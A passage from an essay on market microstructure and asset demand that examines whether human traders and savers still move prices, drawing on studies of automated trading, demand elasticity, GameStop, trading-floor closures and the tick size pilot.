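Suppose one market has 100 manual orders an hour, each moving the price by 0.1 basis points. They contribute 100 × 0.1², or 1. Another market has four manual orders an hour, each moving the price by 0.5 basis points, and they contribute 4 × 0.5², also 1. If all other orders are the same, the manual information share is identical in the two markets, even though each manual order in the second moves the price five times as far.

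On EBS both quantities fell. Chaboud and colleagues report that in 2008 a manual order had a considerably larger permanent price impact than an automated order of the same size, but that by the end of the period the manual order had the smaller impact.

A rough calculation suggests how much of the result the falling volume could explain by itself. If all market orders had equal impact and were independent, manual traders would account for the same fraction of market orders' information share as of their volume. In 2008, manual traders placed 65 percent of the volume and market orders' information share was 40 to 50 percent, so the manual share would have been 26 to 33 percent. In 2017, the corresponding figures were 15 percent and 20 percent, which would have given a manual share of 3 percent. These estimates are close to the measured shares, so a manual share near zero is roughly what one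 should expect when manual traders place few of the market orders and market orders explain little of the price movement, even if individual manual orders still carry information.

The study's published numbers are not enough to calculate a more exact split. The price impacts listed for the weeks around the rule changes are supposed to be for orders of €1 million, but at each date they are almost exactly proportional to the square roots of the information shares. For example, just before the June 2009 change, the manual impact was 0.136 basis points and the high-frequency firms' was 0.080, a ratio of 1.7, and the square roots of their shares had a ratio of 1.6. This would be a strange coincidence for orders of a fixed size, but it would be expected if the figures were for surprises of typical size, which already combine frequency with impact.

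Studies of whether people are losing influence should report the number of manual orders separately from the price impact per order, because a fall in one calls for a different response than a fall in the other. If people trade less but their orders are as informative as ever, more manual trading would restore their share. If they trade as much as before but their orders no longer move prices, more trading would mostly cost them money.

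### Other ways of dividing the traders

The EBS figures stop in 2017, well before households had trading agents. Studies of other markets have divided traders along different lines.

In *Price Discovery in the U.S. Treasury Cash Market*, Harkrader and Puglia (2020) compared trades in American government bonds by registered dealers and by principal trading firms, which trade for their own profit and are often high-frequency traders. Trades had a high permanent impact on prices when a principal trading firm had posted the limit order, while dealers' trades had more impact when the dealer sent the market order. This is another reason to doubt comparisons based only on market orders, which would miss the trades where principal trading firms matter most.

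*The Informativeness of Retail and Institutional Trades*, a conference paper, divides stock traders by whose money is at stake. It attributes about 13.5 percent of the daily variance of price changes to informed trades by institutions and 2.5 percent to those by retail investors. A bank's switch to algorithms would not by itself change these numbers, so they are better than the EBS shares for judging whether savers and fund managers still influence prices.

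Prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections, have produced the newest data. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) sorted users of the American platform Kalshi by how often they traded. Those with more than 5,000 trades were 0.2 percent of users and accounted for 78.7 percent of the dollar volume in election markets. They earned 1.5 percent on their money, while people who traded only once lost 55.9 percent. The paper infers from the volumes and profits that the heaviest traders set the prices, but it does not estimate information shares. A user with 5,000 trades could be running a program or trading by hand.

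Polymarket, a competitor of Kalshi's, records its trades on a public blockchain. The *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) contains every trade on its first exchange from November 2022 to April 2026 and shows which side started each one. A vector autoregression needs signed order flow, and the standard methods of guessing the sign did no better than chance on these trades. The most common method was right 49.83 percent of the time. It labelled too many trades as purchases when prices were low and too few when they were high, so estimates of a group's impact would be wrong even with millions of trades. With the true signs, researchers could calculate information shares for groups of accounts on Polymarket, but they would first need to identify the accounts run by software.

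## Investor demand: how people's money moves prices over months and years

The model behind the EBS figures looked back about half a minute, but a household may take years to change how it saves. To estimate savers' influence, economists compare who owns which shares at the end of each quarter instead of studying individual orders.

Suppose ten million households each move $5,000 from bond funds into share funds over three months, in a stock market worth $50 trillion. The total is $50 billion, or less than $800 million a day, which is too little for anyone to detect its effect on the price in any one minute. But by the end of the quarter, the households' funds have bought 0.1 percent of the market from other investors, who had to be willing to sell it.

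How far the price must rise to persuade them depends on their demand elasticity, the percentage by which investors cut their holdings when the price rises by 1 percent:

price rise in percent = percentage of the market bought / demand elasticity

If the elasticity is 0.2, the price rises by 0.5 percent, which adds $250 billion to the market's value. If the elasticity is 2, the price rises by 0.05 percent, which adds $25 billion. The inverse of the elasticity, called the multiplier, is how many dollars of market value each dollar of purchases adds. Here the multipliers are 5 and 0.5, so the same decision by the same households has ten times as much influence in the first market as in the second.

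### Estimating demand from holdings

A demand system is a set of equations for how many shares of each company every investor would hold at any given prices. Koijen, Richmond and Yogo (2023), in *Which Investors Matter for Equity Valuations and Expected Returns?*, estimated one from the holdings that large American institutions reported each quarter from 2000 to 2019. They attributed all remaining shares to households. People's savings in mutual and pension funds therefore appear under the institutions that manage them.

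In simplified form, investor i's demand for a share is

holding relative to other assets = exp(a + b × log price + c × characteristics) × latent demand

The price is measured relative to the company's book value. The characteristics include the company's size, sales, dividends and environmental score. Latent demand covers whatever else makes the investor want the share. The investor's elasticity is roughly 1 − b. Even hedge funds, the most price-sensitive institutions in the data, had an average elasticity of only about 0.5.

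Estimating b is difficult because latent demand also affects the price. If a fund and its competitors all like a company for reasons the researchers can't see, the fund will hold a lot of it when the price is high, and a simple comparison would suggest that high prices attract the fund. To avoid this, Koijen and colleagues used price differences that came from other investors' mandates, the rules about what each may hold, rather than from the fund's own opinion. Yogo (2025), in *Demand System Asset Pricing*, gives the example of a banking fund that can buy J.P. Morgan but not Walmart. Its money raises the price of J.P. Morgan for a reason that shouldn't directly affect a fund that can buy both. The researchers inferred each investor's mandate from what it had held over the previous three years, so changing opinions could still have affected the estimates. The results held up when they varied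 this definition.

With the equations, researchers can change one group's demand or wealth, let other investors respond, and find the prices at which total demand equals the number of shares. Suppose index funds own 40 percent of a company and have an elasticity of 0.1, while other funds own 60 percent and have an elasticity of 0.5. The average elasticity, weighted by holdings, is 0.34. Savers then put more money into the index funds, which at the old price would want 5 percent more shares than they hold, or 2 percent of all the company's shares. The price has to rise by 2/0.34, or about 5.9 percent. If the other funds also had an elasticity of 0.1, it would have to rise by 20 percent, so the savers' influence depends heavily on how readily other investors sell as the price rises.

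### The move to passive investing

Passive funds hold shares in proportion to their market value, while active funds depart from those proportions. Koijen and colleagues found that the part of the average institution's portfolio that departed from market proportions fell from 38.9 percent at the end of 2007 to 32.8 percent at the end of 2016. About four fifths of the fall came from money moving to more passive institutions, and the rest from institutions changing their strategies.

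The researchers then calculated what share prices would have been in 2016 if the institutions that existed in both 2007 and 2016 had kept the same proportions of the money as in 2007. These prices differed from the actual ones by 14 percent on average, weighted by company size, with some higher and others lower. But price informativeness, which is how well share prices predict companies' profits three years later, hardly changed, apparently because money had not, on average, moved from better-informed institutions to worse-informed ones.

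The 14 percent estimate depends on the model, which holds each institution's demand equation and each company's behaviour fixed. If the estimate is roughly right, the shift to passive funds greatly changed companies' relative values, although few of the savers involved can have intended that. A study that checked only whether prices had become less accurate would have found almost no influence.

A dollar's effect on prices also depends on what kind of investor manages it. In a similar calculation, moving all hedge fund money to other institutions changed share values by $3.58 per dollar of hedge fund wealth, compared with about $1 per dollar for passive funds. Hedge funds hold unusual portfolios, and the institutions that would replace them respond less to prices. The calculation held households' directly owned wealth constant, so it doesn't provide a comparable figure for households.

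### The inelastic markets hypothesis

These elasticities describe demand for individual companies. Demand for the whole market should be less elastic, because an investor who thinks Ford is too expensive can buy General Motors instead, but one who thinks all shares are too expensive has to leave the stock market. Gabaix and Koijen (2021), in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations*, estimated an elasticity of about 0.2. On their estimates, moving $1 from bonds into shares adds $3 to $8 to the market's value, most likely about $5. They call this the inelastic markets hypothesis.

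Standard models imply an elasticity of 10 to 20, so $1 of buying would add only 5 to 10 cents to the market's value. Gabaix and Koijen also ran two surveys, with 294 responses in total, asking how much a lasting $1 billion purchase would add to the market's value. The median answer in both was zero. Traders have long explained rising prices by saying there were more buyers than sellers. Economists smile at this explanation because every trade has a buyer and a seller. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) suggests that Gabaix and Koijen's work may change that attitude.

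Their basic explanation is that many funds have rigid mandates. Suppose one fund owns the entire stock market and must keep 80 percent of its money in shares. It has $80 in shares and $20 in bonds. Savers now give it another $1.25, of which it wants to put $1 into shares. Nobody else has any shares to sell, so their price has to rise until the fund no longer wants more. The fund has $21.25 in bonds and cash, so its shares reach 80 percent of the total when they are worth $85. The $1 meant for shares has raised their value by $5. A fund that could cut its holdings when shares looked expensive would dampen the rise.

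To estimate the effect in real data, Gabaix and Koijen needed purchases that shared news had not caused. Their method, granular instrumental variables, relies on the decisions of large investors. Suppose three groups own 60, 30 and 10 percent of the market. Good news makes each want 1 percent more shares, and the largest group wants another 1 percent for its own reasons. The average increase is 1.6 percent when weighted by size and about 1.33 percent when unweighted. Subtracting the unweighted average from the weighted one removes the effect of the news, which was the same for every group, and leaves about 0.27 percent due only to the largest group's own decision. If prices tend to rise when this difference is large, shared news can't be the reason.

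News doesn't usually affect every investor sector equally, so Gabaix and Koijen first had to estimate how each sector responded to it and remove that response. Their main data had only twelve sectors. In *Granular Instrumental Variables*, Hahn, He and colleagues (2026) developed a version of the method for small numbers of sectors and applied it to data through 2025. They estimated a multiplier of about 4.5, but the method's assumptions failed a statistical test, perhaps because the sectors have different elasticities. When they used only the six largest sectors, which own over 97 percent of the shares, the assumptions passed the test and the estimated multiplier was 9.4. Gabaix and Koijen's original method gave a negative multiplier for the same six sectors, which would mean that purchases lower prices.

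Another explanation for a large multiplier is that the order book has little buying and selling interest close to the current price. *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (2026) reports that the physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud derived a large multiplier this way. Studies of individual trades can imply even larger ones. In an example from Gabaix and Koijen, buying 2.5 percent of a day's volume permanently raises a share's price by 0.15 percent. If the whole company changes hands once a year, that purchase is only 0.01 percent of its shares, so the multiplier is 15. They suggest that such trades are often slices of a larger purchase, so the multiplier for the whole purchase is much smaller. The finding that uninformed orders have a lasting impact close to zero suggests a small multiplier, and I know of no study that reconciles it with the large estimates.

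### What the elasticity estimates leave out

The most serious objection is that measured elasticity depends on how long a price change lasts. *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets* (van Binsbergen, David and Opp, 2025) uses the example of a hypothetical, unexpected promise by the Federal Reserve to keep an asset's price 1 percent higher for exactly one year. Investors have little reason to sell straight away, because they can resell at the higher price for most of the year. A researcher who saw their unchanged holdings would estimate an elasticity of zero. But the same investors would rush to sell just before the year ends, so they are very sensitive to prices. The paper's calculations put the measured elasticity at 1/730 of the true one if investors can trade daily and a price change lasts two years on average.

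In a conference discussion of the paper, Chaudhry (2026) replied that there is more than one true elasticity. If a shop cuts the price of cereal by 10 percent for one day, customers stock up, but if the cut is permanent, they buy only a little more. Chaudhry expresses the multiplier as

multiplier = 1 / (ζ + κφ)

Here ζ is the elasticity for a permanent price change, κ is the elasticity for a very brief one, and φ is the speed at which the extra demand fades. With invented values of 0.5 for ζ and 50 for κ, the multiplier is 2 for permanent demand, 1 for demand that fades by 1 percent a day, and about 0.02 for demand that is gone the next day.

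The permanent elasticity is the relevant one for savers who move their pensions for decades. The two sides also disagree less about price effects than the argument suggests. Van Binsbergen and colleagues accept that permanent purchases could plausibly have a market multiplier of 2 or more, even if investors are very price-sensitive. Their objection matters more for what the estimates imply about investors' behaviour.

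Other critics doubt that holdings data can reveal demand for individual shares at all. Fuchs, Fukuda and Neuhann (2025), in *Demand-System Asset Pricing*, show that when two assets are close substitutes, the measured elasticity can be near one even if the true elasticity is nearly infinite. The bias is smaller for broad portfolios, so it casts more doubt on the 14 percent figure for passive investing than on the multiplier for the whole market. Yogo replied that their example does not resemble the stocks in the data and that they misdescribe what the estimator measures. In *A Trilemma for Asset Demand Estimation* (2026), the same critics argue more generally that even perfectly random changes in supply can't identify demand without further assumptions about investors.

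Haddad, He and colleagues (2025) argue more moderately in *Causal Inference for Asset Pricing* that comparisons across shares do identify relative elasticities, under one assumption about how investors substitute between similar assets. Identifying the elasticity of the whole market requires several independent sources of variation over time. He, Kondor and Li (2025) add in *Demand Elasticity in Dynamic Asset Pricing* that a change in supply also changes how risky an asset is. In their model, investors' measured response to expected returns is only about 40 percent of the true response.

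Companies respond to prices too. Wang (2025), in *Estimating Investor Demand Elasticity with Endogenous Firm Responses*, estimates that about 29 percent of the initial price rise after money flows into mutual funds reflects real improvements at companies, which time their share sales to take advantage of the demand. Removing this part raises the estimated elasticity from 1.2 to 1.7. That correction makes sense for measuring investors' behaviour, but under the counterfactual definition the improvements would be part of the savers' influence.

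Low demand elasticities may also have an ordinary explanation. Davis, Kargar and Li (2024), in *Why is Asset Demand Inelastic?*, find that price changes predict future returns only weakly and that shares are poor substitutes for one another, so investors have less reason to trade against price changes than classic models assume. Kocherlakota (2025), in *Log-Linear Relative Asset Demand*, objects that the demand equations fit standard portfolio theory badly.

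The next table shows what the competing numbers imply for the households that bought 0.1 percent of the market.

| Basis | Multiplier | Price rise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard models | 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.005 to 0.01% |
| Permanent purchases, van Binsbergen and colleagues | About 2 or more | About 0.2% or more |
| Gabaix and Koijen | 3 to 8 | 0.3 to 0.8% |
| Twelve sectors to 2025, Hahn and colleagues | 4.5 | 0.45% |
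| Six largest sectors to 2025, Hahn and colleagues | 9.4 | 0.94% |

Lasting shifts in savings probably move the market far more than standard models predict, but the size of the effect is much less certain. The households' $50 billion adds $100 billion if the multiplier is 2 and $470 billion if it is 9.4.

### GameStop

In January 2021, hundreds of thousands of small investors bought shares in GameStop, a struggling American chain of video-game shops. Many encouraged one another on the online forum WallStreetBets. The share price rose from about $17 on 8 January to a peak of $483 on 28 January. In a report that October, the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the number of individual accounts trading the shares had grown from about 10,000 at the start of January to nearly 900,000 on 27 January.

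Professional traders were on both sides. Some hedge funds had sold GameStop short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Short positions exceeded the number of shares available for public trading. As the price rose, some of these funds bought shares to limit their losses, which pushed the price up further. Other funds, including high-frequency traders, joined the rally and profited from it.

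The regulator's staff concluded that positive sentiment, rather than short sellers' buying, had sustained the rise over several weeks. They found that short sellers' purchases contributed to some of the sharpest rises but were a small part of all buying, and that the price stayed high after the direct effect of those purchases should have faded. These findings count against a popular explanation that households had merely set off a panic among short sellers. The staff also found no evidence of a "gamma squeeze", in which dealers who have sold options buy the shares to protect themselves.

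The events of 28 January are better evidence that household buying moved the price. After the clearing house that guarantees trades demanded more collateral, several brokers, including Robinhood, stopped customers from buying GameStop but still let them sell. The shares closed 44 percent lower than the day before. The next day brokers allowed limited purchases again, and the shares rose 68 percent. The restrictions were also alarming news, so the fall probably overstates the effect of a pause in household buying alone.

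By 4 February the price had fallen to $53.50, about 89 percent below its peak but still three times its level on 8 January. Some of that increase might have happened anyway, because GameStop had announced new directors with experience in online retail. Between April and June, the company sold 8.5 million new shares for about $1.7 billion. Although computers handled the orders, households' choices had helped a shrinking retailer raise more money than the whole company was worth at the start of the year. They could do this because so many of them chose the same small company at once.

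### When owners no longer choose

Much household money enters the market with far less deliberation. Many American employers put their employees' pension contributions into target-date funds unless the employees choose otherwise. These funds hold a mix of shares and bonds and shift towards bonds as retirement approaches. Gabaix and Koijen cite a study of retirement savers who held 79.2 percent of their portfolios in shares on average. At the end of 2008, after share prices had collapsed, the figure was still 76.4 percent, partly because of target-date funds.

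A fund that keeps a steady mix of shares and bonds has to buy shares in a crash. If it has $80 in shares and $20 in bonds and shares fall by 40 percent, it is left with $48 in shares and has to buy another $6.40 worth to get back to 80 percent. It buys the same amount whether a saver is terrified of shares or thinks they are a bargain, unless the saver acts on that opinion. Savers still influence the market by deciding how much to save, and they can take their money elsewhere. As with the supervisor's unused veto, the option to leave matters even if nobody uses it, provided that fund companies consider the risk of losing customers when they choose the mix.

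Whoever sets a fund's mix of shares and bonds can have a large influence on prices without owning any of the money. If a committee in charge of $1 trillion in target-date funds raised the proportion in shares by one percentage point, most of the savers would never hear about it, but the funds would move $10 billion from bonds into shares. With a multiplier of 5, that would raise the stock market's value by $50 billion.

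Automated advisers, which choose funds from a customer's answers to a questionnaire, fall somewhere in between. A customer who reports a lower tolerance for losses will usually have less money put in shares, so that preference has influence, but preferences the questionnaire doesn't cover have none. Changing one answer at a time, as with a trading agent's instructions, would show how much each preference matters.

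When more savings follow fixed rules, demand becomes less elastic and each remaining decision moves prices further, much as impact per order rises in Kyle's model when savers leave. A high multiplier is therefore poor evidence that households in general have influence. Estimating their influence also requires knowing how much money moved because somebody decided to move it. Fund companies could work this out from their account records by separating deliberate switches, withdrawals and changes in contributions from automatic payments and rebalancing. If deliberate decisions moved a net amount equal to 0.02 percent of the market's value into shares in a quarter, and the multiplier was 5, those decisions raised prices by 0.1 percent, regardless of how much of the market households owned.

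## What happens when human traders are removed

Another way to test whether people matter in a market is to remove them and see what changes. Economists can rarely do this in a real market, so they look for natural experiments. These are events that affect one group of traders or stocks but not a similar group, for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study. In March 2020, for example, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) closed its trading floor because of the COVID-19 pandemic, while electronic trading continued.

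### Difference-in-differences

Suppose one exchange closes its floor during a crisis and another exchange never had a floor. Their average spreads change as follows:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange that closed its floor | 4 cents | 6 cents | +2 cents |
| Electronic exchange | 2 cents | 3 cents | +1 cent |

A simple before-and-after comparison would blame the closure for the whole 2-cent rise. But the spread also rose by a cent on the exchange that closed nothing, presumably because of the crisis. The difference-in-differences method subtracts that cent:

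effect = (6 − 4) − (3 − 2) = 1 cent

The counterfactual is the spread the first exchange would have had with its floor open. The method estimates this at 5 cents, which is right only if the two exchanges' spreads would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. If the first exchange lists more airlines and oil companies, and the crisis makes those harder to value, its spread might have reached 6 cents even with the floor open.

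The estimated effect can also depend on whether changes in spreads are measured in absolute or percentage terms. In the example, spreads rose by 50 percent on both exchanges, so if both would have changed by the same percentage without the closure, the closure had no effect on spreads.

Researchers cannot check the assumption directly, but they can check whether the two groups moved together before the human traders were removed and whether the gap closes when the traders return.

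### The New York floor

The NYSE shut its floor on 23 March 2020, because two people there had caught COVID-19. Earlier closures, after Hurricane Sandy and the attacks of 11 September 2001, had stopped all trading, so researchers could not use them to measure what the floor added.

When the New York Stock Exchange closed its trading floor in 2020, about 80 percent of its volume was already electronic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020). Floor brokers could no longer trade, but the designated market makers, firms required to keep trading orderly in their assigned stocks, continued remotely. Flanagan (2020) reported in *Trading Loses ‘Color’* that, with the floor closed, no person would step in if a market maker's algorithm failed to open a stock in the morning.

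*Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) used difference-in-differences to study the floor closure and found that it led to wider spreads and larger pricing errors. *Not so fast, robots* (Manne, 2023), an article from Roesch's university, reports that the study compared NYSE stocks with similar ones on Nasdaq, which is fully electronic, and that pricing errors rose by 2 to 6 percent. If the price of a $50 share is typically wrong by 2.5 cents, a 6 percent increase adds 0.15 cents. That is small, but more than one would expect if the floor had no effect on trading.

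The exchange's own researchers also found that spreads widened. But they had no comparison group, and share prices went from a record fall before the human traders were removed to a rebound afterward.

The closure removed both the floor brokers and the privileges that only they have. A commentary by a former NYSE researcher, published by John Lothian News, listed what clients had lost. Brokers could enter orders for the end of the day after everyone else's deadline. Their orders could also share in a trade with earlier orders at the same price, whereas other exchanges fill the earliest order first. Clients also lost the brokers' knowledge of what other traders were doing. If trading got worse, the missing privileges could have been the cause, and software with the same privileges might have done as well as the brokers.

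The floor reopened in two stages, which helps separate these explanations. About 80 floor brokers, a quarter of the total, returned on 26 May, according to SIFMA's *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened*. They could use late orders again at once, as NYSE (2020) announced, but the market makers stayed away. Some market makers returned on 17 June, and the exchange published a daily list of stocks that still had no market maker on the floor. Restoring the brokers' late orders therefore can't explain any further improvement in June.

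Brogaard and colleagues concluded from the two reopenings that people meeting in person exchange valuable information that algorithms lack. In June, though, market makers still could not accept spoken bids and offers from brokers, according to a filing published by the SEC, the American securities regulator. If talking helped, it was probably through ordinary conversation rather than spoken orders. Roesch added that brokers are also useful because clients can leave them some latitude in how to trade. Clients give execution algorithms latitude too, but a broker can use information that nobody thought to put in the settings.

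### Better closing auctions without the brokers

Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, studied the same closure and found that the closing auction improved. In this auction, the exchange matches buyers and sellers at a single price at 4 p.m. Funds worth trillions of dollars use that price to value their holdings.

Most investors had to send their orders for the NYSE closing auction by 3:50 p.m. Floor brokers could enter, change or cancel orders called D-Orders until ten seconds before the close. From 3:45 the exchange published a running forecast of the closing price and volume, but it left out D-Orders until 3:55. Until then, other investors had to decide how to trade using a forecast that omitted about a third of the final volume.

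When the NYSE trading floor closed, D-Orders disappeared. The share of the closing auction's final volume already matched at 3:55 rose from 56 to 84 percent. The gap between the forecast price and the final price shrank by more than 100 basis points, or roughly a third. Nasdaq's auctions barely changed, and the NYSE's improvements disappeared when the brokers came back.

That reversal is good evidence that the brokers' orders caused the difference. But a forecast that leaves out late orders will become more accurate when there are none, whether or not the closing price improves. Hu and Murphy tested the closing price separately. During the closure, the jump from the last ordinary trading price to the closing price grew by about 4 basis points relative to Nasdaq, which looks like a deterioration, but only about half of that increase disappeared when the floor reopened. When a closing price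 is wrong, the jump tends to reverse by the next morning, and they found no significant change in how much of each jump reversed.

Hu and Murphy suggested that the larger jumps might have been unrelated to the floor, because many NYSE companies had supply problems that Nasdaq's technology companies did not. This defence is reasonable, but it implies that the parallel trends assumption failed for closing prices. The assumption could then also have failed for the spreads and pricing errors in the other study.

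The published version of *Vestigial Tails?* makes the stronger claim that floor brokers' late orders can create large last-minute imbalances, and that these imbalances explain why closing prices reverse more often on the NYSE than on Nasdaq. It cites the floor closure as evidence that the relationship is causal.

| | Brogaard and colleagues | Hu and Murphy |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | NYSE stocks with similar Nasdaq stocks | NYSE stocks with Nasdaq stocks, mainly large companies |
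| Time of day | Mostly ordinary trading hours | The last 15 minutes and the closing auction |
| Main outcomes | Spreads and pricing errors | Accuracy of the forecast price and volume, and reversals of the closing price |
| Without the floor | Worse | Mostly better |

For most of the day, the two studies don't conflict. Hu and Murphy suggest that both could be right, because the privileges at the close may partly subsidise firms that must also post narrow spreads during the day. The studies disagree about the auction itself, since Roesch told Manne that auction quality got worse. Some of that disagreement probably comes from the word "quality", which can mean an accurate forecast at 3:55 or a small price jump at 4:00.

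The NYSE has a financial interest in this question. Hu and Murphy estimate that it earned between $52 million and $101 million in fees from D-Orders in 2018. On the first day of the reopening, it announced that price jumps in its opening auction were 5 percent smaller than in the week before, while those on Nasdaq were 1 percent larger. This difference-in-differences estimate of 6 percentage points is based on one day. NYSE (2020) later reported that closing auctions with more floor brokers often had smaller price jumps, but brokers choose which auctions to take part in, so they may not have caused the difference.

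Most of the investors whose money the brokers handled kept trading when the floor closed. The exchange's figures show that D-Orders fell from about 30 percent of closing volume to zero, while ordinary closing orders sent before the deadline rose from 50 to 70 percent. Fund managers evidently still wanted to trade at the close and sent their orders electronically. The closure is therefore useful for studying what floor brokers add to a market, but not what happens when investors stop making decisions.

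### The Chicago livestock pits

The floor in New York was empty for only nine weeks. In Chicago, CME Group permanently closed nearly all of its futures pits on 6 July 2015. Traders had called out orders to one another in these pits, which at times handled as much as 40 percent of trading in cattle and hog futures. Before the closure, farmdoc daily (2015), a University of Illinois publication on farm economics, predicted that the electronic markets would become slightly more liquid as the remaining trade moved there.

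In *The effect of pit closure on futures trading*, Gousgounis and Onur (2018) found that after trading pits closed, Treasury futures became cheaper to trade electronically, but livestock futures became more expensive. Taken alone, the livestock result suggests that the market lost something useful when the pits closed.

Gousgounis and Onur (2024) offer a different explanation in *The end of an era*. The livestock pits had attracted large orders from customers in a hurry, and such orders are expensive to execute in any market. When these orders moved to the electronic market, they raised the average trading cost there.

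Gousgounis and Onur found that after the pits closed, the electronic orders of customers who had used them became faster and more expensive on average, while those customers' total trading costs fell. For example, suppose a meat company sends 80 non-urgent orders to the electronic market at a cost of $1 each and 20 urgent orders to the pit at $4 each. After the pit closes, the urgent orders go to the electronic market and cost $3 each. The average cost of the company's electronic orders rises from $1 to $1.40, but the average cost of all its orders falls from $1.60 to $1.40.

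This means that a study measuring only the electronic side of a market could mislead. It is also evidence against the idea that human traders always lower customers' costs. But those costs don't fully measure the pit's value, because some pit traders specialised in complicated trades. Treasury traders said the pit let them move positions from one contract to the next in combinations that the electronic system did not readily offer.

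Another problem is that CME announced the closure five months ahead, so traders could leave early. *The Effect of Pit Closure on Futures Trading* (Gousgounis and Onur, 2016), an earlier conference paper, reports that the cost of trading lumber futures appeared to rise around the announcement. Gousgounis and Onur had not yet tested whether this rise could be due to chance. If traders did react early, a comparison of June with August would miss part of the effect.

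### When a broker's app fails

Outages at retail brokers remove a different group of traders, without notice. *Retail Trader Sophistication and Stock Market Quality* (Eaton, Green and colleagues, 2021) examined stocks popular with households, comparing outages at Robinhood, which attracts inexperienced investors, with outages at traditional retail brokers.

When Robinhood had outages, these stocks became easier to trade and less volatile, and buying and selling were more balanced. When the traditional brokers had outages, the opposite happened. Eaton and colleagues suggest that inexperienced investors tend to buy the same shares at the same time. A market maker who sells to all of them takes on a large, risky position and charges more as a result.

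News big enough to crash a broker's app also makes prices more volatile. That can't easily explain the Robinhood result, because volatility fell during those outages, but it could explain some of the rise in volatility during outages at traditional brokers. The evidence that experienced households improve the market is therefore somewhat weaker than the evidence that inexperienced ones harm it.

A doctoral thesis, *Retail investors and the pricing of accounting information*, used outages at large brokers such as Fidelity and Charles Schwab to show that retail investors help to price companies' earnings announcements. This fits Eaton and colleagues' finding that some households improve the market. A study that put all households into one group could easily have found that they make no difference, because the helpful and harmful effects would partly cancel.

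An outage can also remove software while people keep trading. Xiaoxue He found in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* that retail trading fell by about 6 percent when ChatGPT was unavailable. Some orders that look entirely manual therefore depend on a language model.

### Slowing the programs down

If fast programs have reduced people's influence, slowing the programs should bring some of it back. An American experiment between October 2016 and October 2018 allows a test of this. Regulators designed it to learn whether a larger tick size, the smallest step between two prices, would improve trading in smaller companies. They raised the tick from 1 cent to 5 cents for about 1,200 randomly chosen stocks and left it at 1 cent for about 1,400 others. Because the choice was random, the two groups should have moved alike without the change, apart from chance, so parallel trends is a much safer assumption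 here than it was in New York.

A larger tick makes speed less valuable. To get ahead of another buyer, a program has to offer 5 cents more instead of 1, and quotes need updating less often. In *Tick Size Tolls*, Lee and Watts (2018) estimated that algorithmic trading fell by about 11 percent in the 5-cent stocks. They could not see who sent each order, so they relied on indirect signs such as the number of cancelled orders per trade.

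They then looked for evidence that people were doing more research. In the days before an earnings announcement, more people downloaded the 5-cent companies' filings from the regulator's website. Share prices before the announcement also reflected more of the earnings news. Normally, about 47 percent of the price change in the month up to an announcement came in the few days around it, but for the 5-cent companies this proportion fell.

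According to Lee, programs detect when a fund starts a large purchase and buy the same shares before the fund has finished. The program then takes part of the profit from research the fund paid for, so research is more profitable when there are fewer such programs. Lee told Andrews (2021), in *The Fast and the Incurious*, that large funds came back once these programs had left.

Albuquerque, Song and Yao studied the same experiment and report in *The price effects of liquidity shocks* that prices became less efficient in the 5-cent stocks. Lee and Watts think both findings can hold, because a market can absorb public news more slowly while its traders uncover more news themselves. In the published version of *Tick Size Tolls*, they narrowed the question in the title from price discovery in general to the discovery of earnings news.

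Besides slowing down programs, the experiment's larger tick reduced trading costs for institutions and raised them for small investors, according to two earlier studies that Lee and Watts cited. Funds may therefore have done more research because acting on it was cheaper, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of having fewer programs.

Some market makers moved from the 1-cent stocks to the 5-cent stocks, where profits were better, and algorithmic trading declined in the 1-cent stocks too. Random assignment does not prevent this kind of spillover. If algorithmic trading fell by, say, 15 percent in the 5-cent stocks and 4 percent in the 1-cent stocks, the difference-in-differences estimate would be a decline of only 11 percentage points.

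The experiment is the best evidence so far that automated trading can affect how much people contribute to prices, not only how they enter their orders. It covered companies worth at most $3 billion, and Lee cautioned that the effect could be different for large ones.

### Better markets and different prices

Most of these studies measure market quality, or how cheaply and accurately a market trades. Whether people's views change where prices settle is a separate question, and people could matter for one and not the other. Here are two invented cases:

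| What people do | Spread with them | Spread without them | Price after three months with them | Price after three months without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brokers help large buyers and sellers find each other | 4 cents | 6 cents | $50 | $50 |
| Savers decide to own more of the company | 4 cents | 4 cents | $55 | $50 |

The brokers make trading cheaper but don't affect where the price settles. The savers raise the price by 10 percent, though someone who studied only spreads would conclude that they make no difference.

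The findings from New York and Chicago mostly concern people in the brokers' position. Spreads can't show what the savers do, and pricing errors may not either. Researchers usually measure these errors against an efficient price they estimate from the same market's prices. If a market without people settled $5 too low and stayed there, the estimated efficient price would also be $5 too low, and the errors would look normal.

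Before comparing share prices on the two exchanges, a researcher has to know which way people were pushing each price. People would like some prices to be higher and others lower, so the effects of removing them would largely cancel out in an average.

*Retail Option Traders and the Implied Volatility Surface* (Eaton, Green and colleagues, 2022) comes close to testing the removal of human traders by studying broker outages, which interrupt households' trading. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. Its implied volatility is the size of future share price moves that would justify the option's price, so a higher option price means higher implied volatility. Households mostly buy options, but they tend to sell long-dated options to sell shares. During the outages, implied volatility fell overall, especially for the options that households buy, but rose for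 long-dated options. Both changes are what one would expect if households' buying had been raising option prices and their selling had been lowering them.

That is evidence that households influenced the level of prices, at least while the outage lasted. The ban on buying GameStop shares in January 2021 was a similar test of household demand. Its effect was much larger, but it is much harder to rule out other causes. Neither event shows where prices would have settled if households had stayed away for a year.

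Albuquerque, Song and Yao found that the larger tick lowered share prices in some of the test groups, where shares had also become harder to trade. Investors will pay less for a share that is expensive to sell. Floor brokers who narrow the spread could therefore raise a company's share price slightly without having any opinion about the company.

If research before an earnings announcement uncovers only what the company is about to publish, it changes when the price moves but may not change where it ends up. Moving the price a few weeks earlier can still matter to a company that sells new shares in the meantime. Research can also uncover things that the company was never going to announce, which could change the price for years.

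### What stays in the market

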